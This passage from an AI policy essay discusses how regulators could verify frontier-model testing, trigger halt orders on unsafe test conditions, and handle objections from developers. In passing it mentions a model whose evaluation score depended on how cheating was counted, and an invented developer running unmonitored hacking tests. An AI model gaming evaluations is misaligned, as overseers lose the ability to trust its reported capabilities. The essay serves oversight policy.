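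The tester, not the developer, should decide when to close an entry. The register would list a repair as "repair claimed" until someone had checked it. This would apply to the repairs OpenAI reported making to its monitoring system, for example. The register should also show the age of every open entry, because a count of closed findings alone would hide unresolved disagreements, as the NTSB's acceptance rate does.

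Three AI policy organisations, the Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, have written an open letter to EU leaders. Uuk reports that they want the EU to build the capacity to verify providers' claims, including their evaluation results, because the Act's most demanding duties rely on self-declarations.

### Triggers for an order and the power to halt

An agency could also commit in advance to issuing an order when a finding meets set criteria. CISA's latest directive does this for software flaws. For frontier AI, the trigger could be a model's test score or the conditions of the test, and these two triggers would work very differently.

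Suppose an agency tests 100 models, five of them dangerous, and orders a halt whenever a model's score exceeds a threshold. The test correctly flags four of the five dangerous models and wrongly flags ten of the 95 safe ones. Ten of the agency's 14 orders, or 71%, therefore halt a safe model. METR's results for GPT-5.6 Sol suggest that real scores could be even less dependable. The model's score would have been well below a 50-hour threshold or far above it, depending on how METR counted cheating.

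The conditions of a test are easier to establish. An inspector can try to reach an outside address from inside the test environment and check whether anyone is monitoring the run and able to stop it. A rule might require a developer to suspend a hacking test immediately if the environment has an unapproved connection and no live monitoring, and to fix the environment before restarting. The rule would apply to the invented developer if nobody was watching its runs, and no one would have to decide how dangerous its model was.

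None of the authorities described here clearly has that power over tests. The EU's strongest measures concern a model's availability on the market, so the Commission could keep the new model from European customers, but the developer could go on testing it through the open connection. If an order halted only the testing, the company might release or use the model with less testing. An order to stop an unsafe test should also prevent release until the developer has completed a safe one. The company would then bear the cost of the delay and have a good reason to make the repair quickly.

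### Objections from governors, developers and testers

Newsom's veto message in 2024 argued that rules for a technology in its infancy had to be adaptable, and that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models might give the public a false sense of security. Anthropic raised a related objection to an early version of the same bill. It wrote that safety practices were still developing, and that a state agency might simply be wrong about what prevents a catastrophe and then impose its mistake on everyone. (It became more favourable after amendments, and in 2025 it endorsed SB 53.)

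Both objections apply more strongly to rules that prescribe a particular test or set a score. Virkkunen herself says that the models have become so advanced that they are increasingly difficult to evaluate. If a regulator had written its test methods into law in 2024, it would now be relying on tasks that the strongest models complete easily. But a rule that a hacking test must not reach strangers' computers without permission is unlikely to become outdated. Regulators can also revise the details without a new statute, as CISA did when it replaced its patching directive in June. The Commission has put its advice on outside evaluations in guidance that it can rewrite.

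Another objection is that developers would stop cooperating with testers whose findings could lead to an order. The Senate committee that designed the CSB had a similar worry in 1989. The concern is serious for AI testing because AISI's most productive work with OpenAI depended on access that the company could have refused.

The Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body in London, argued in 2024 that voluntary access left testers dependent on the companies they were testing, and that the UK's AI Safety Institute (AISI) needed statutory powers. The EU has chosen to use statutory powers. However, a legal power guarantees officials only what they know to ask for. A hostile company can hand over a model's weights without mentioning an odd result that one of its engineers recently noticed.

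A law on AI testing could keep some of that candour by following aviation, where the FAA generally doesn't fine an airline that promptly discloses its own violation and corrects it. The law could spare a developer from penalties for a weakness that it reported, or that a tester found through access the developer had volunteered, as long as the developer completed the repair on time. The invented developer, whose engineers kept quiet for two months, wouldn't qualify. If it had told AISI in the first week, it would still have had to close the connection, but it wouldn't have been fined.

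Regulators may also leave their powers unused. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, one of the groups that urged the Commission in July to act early, told Soares that the first three to six months of enforcement were "likely to set the tone for years". Enforcement is now in its fifth month. The open letter asks the Commission to follow its questions with evaluations and, where justified, fines and removal from the market. Trump has already accused the EU of "robbing" American companies over an €890 million fine on Google under a different law, so the first fine on an American AI developer is likely to have political as well as legal consequences.
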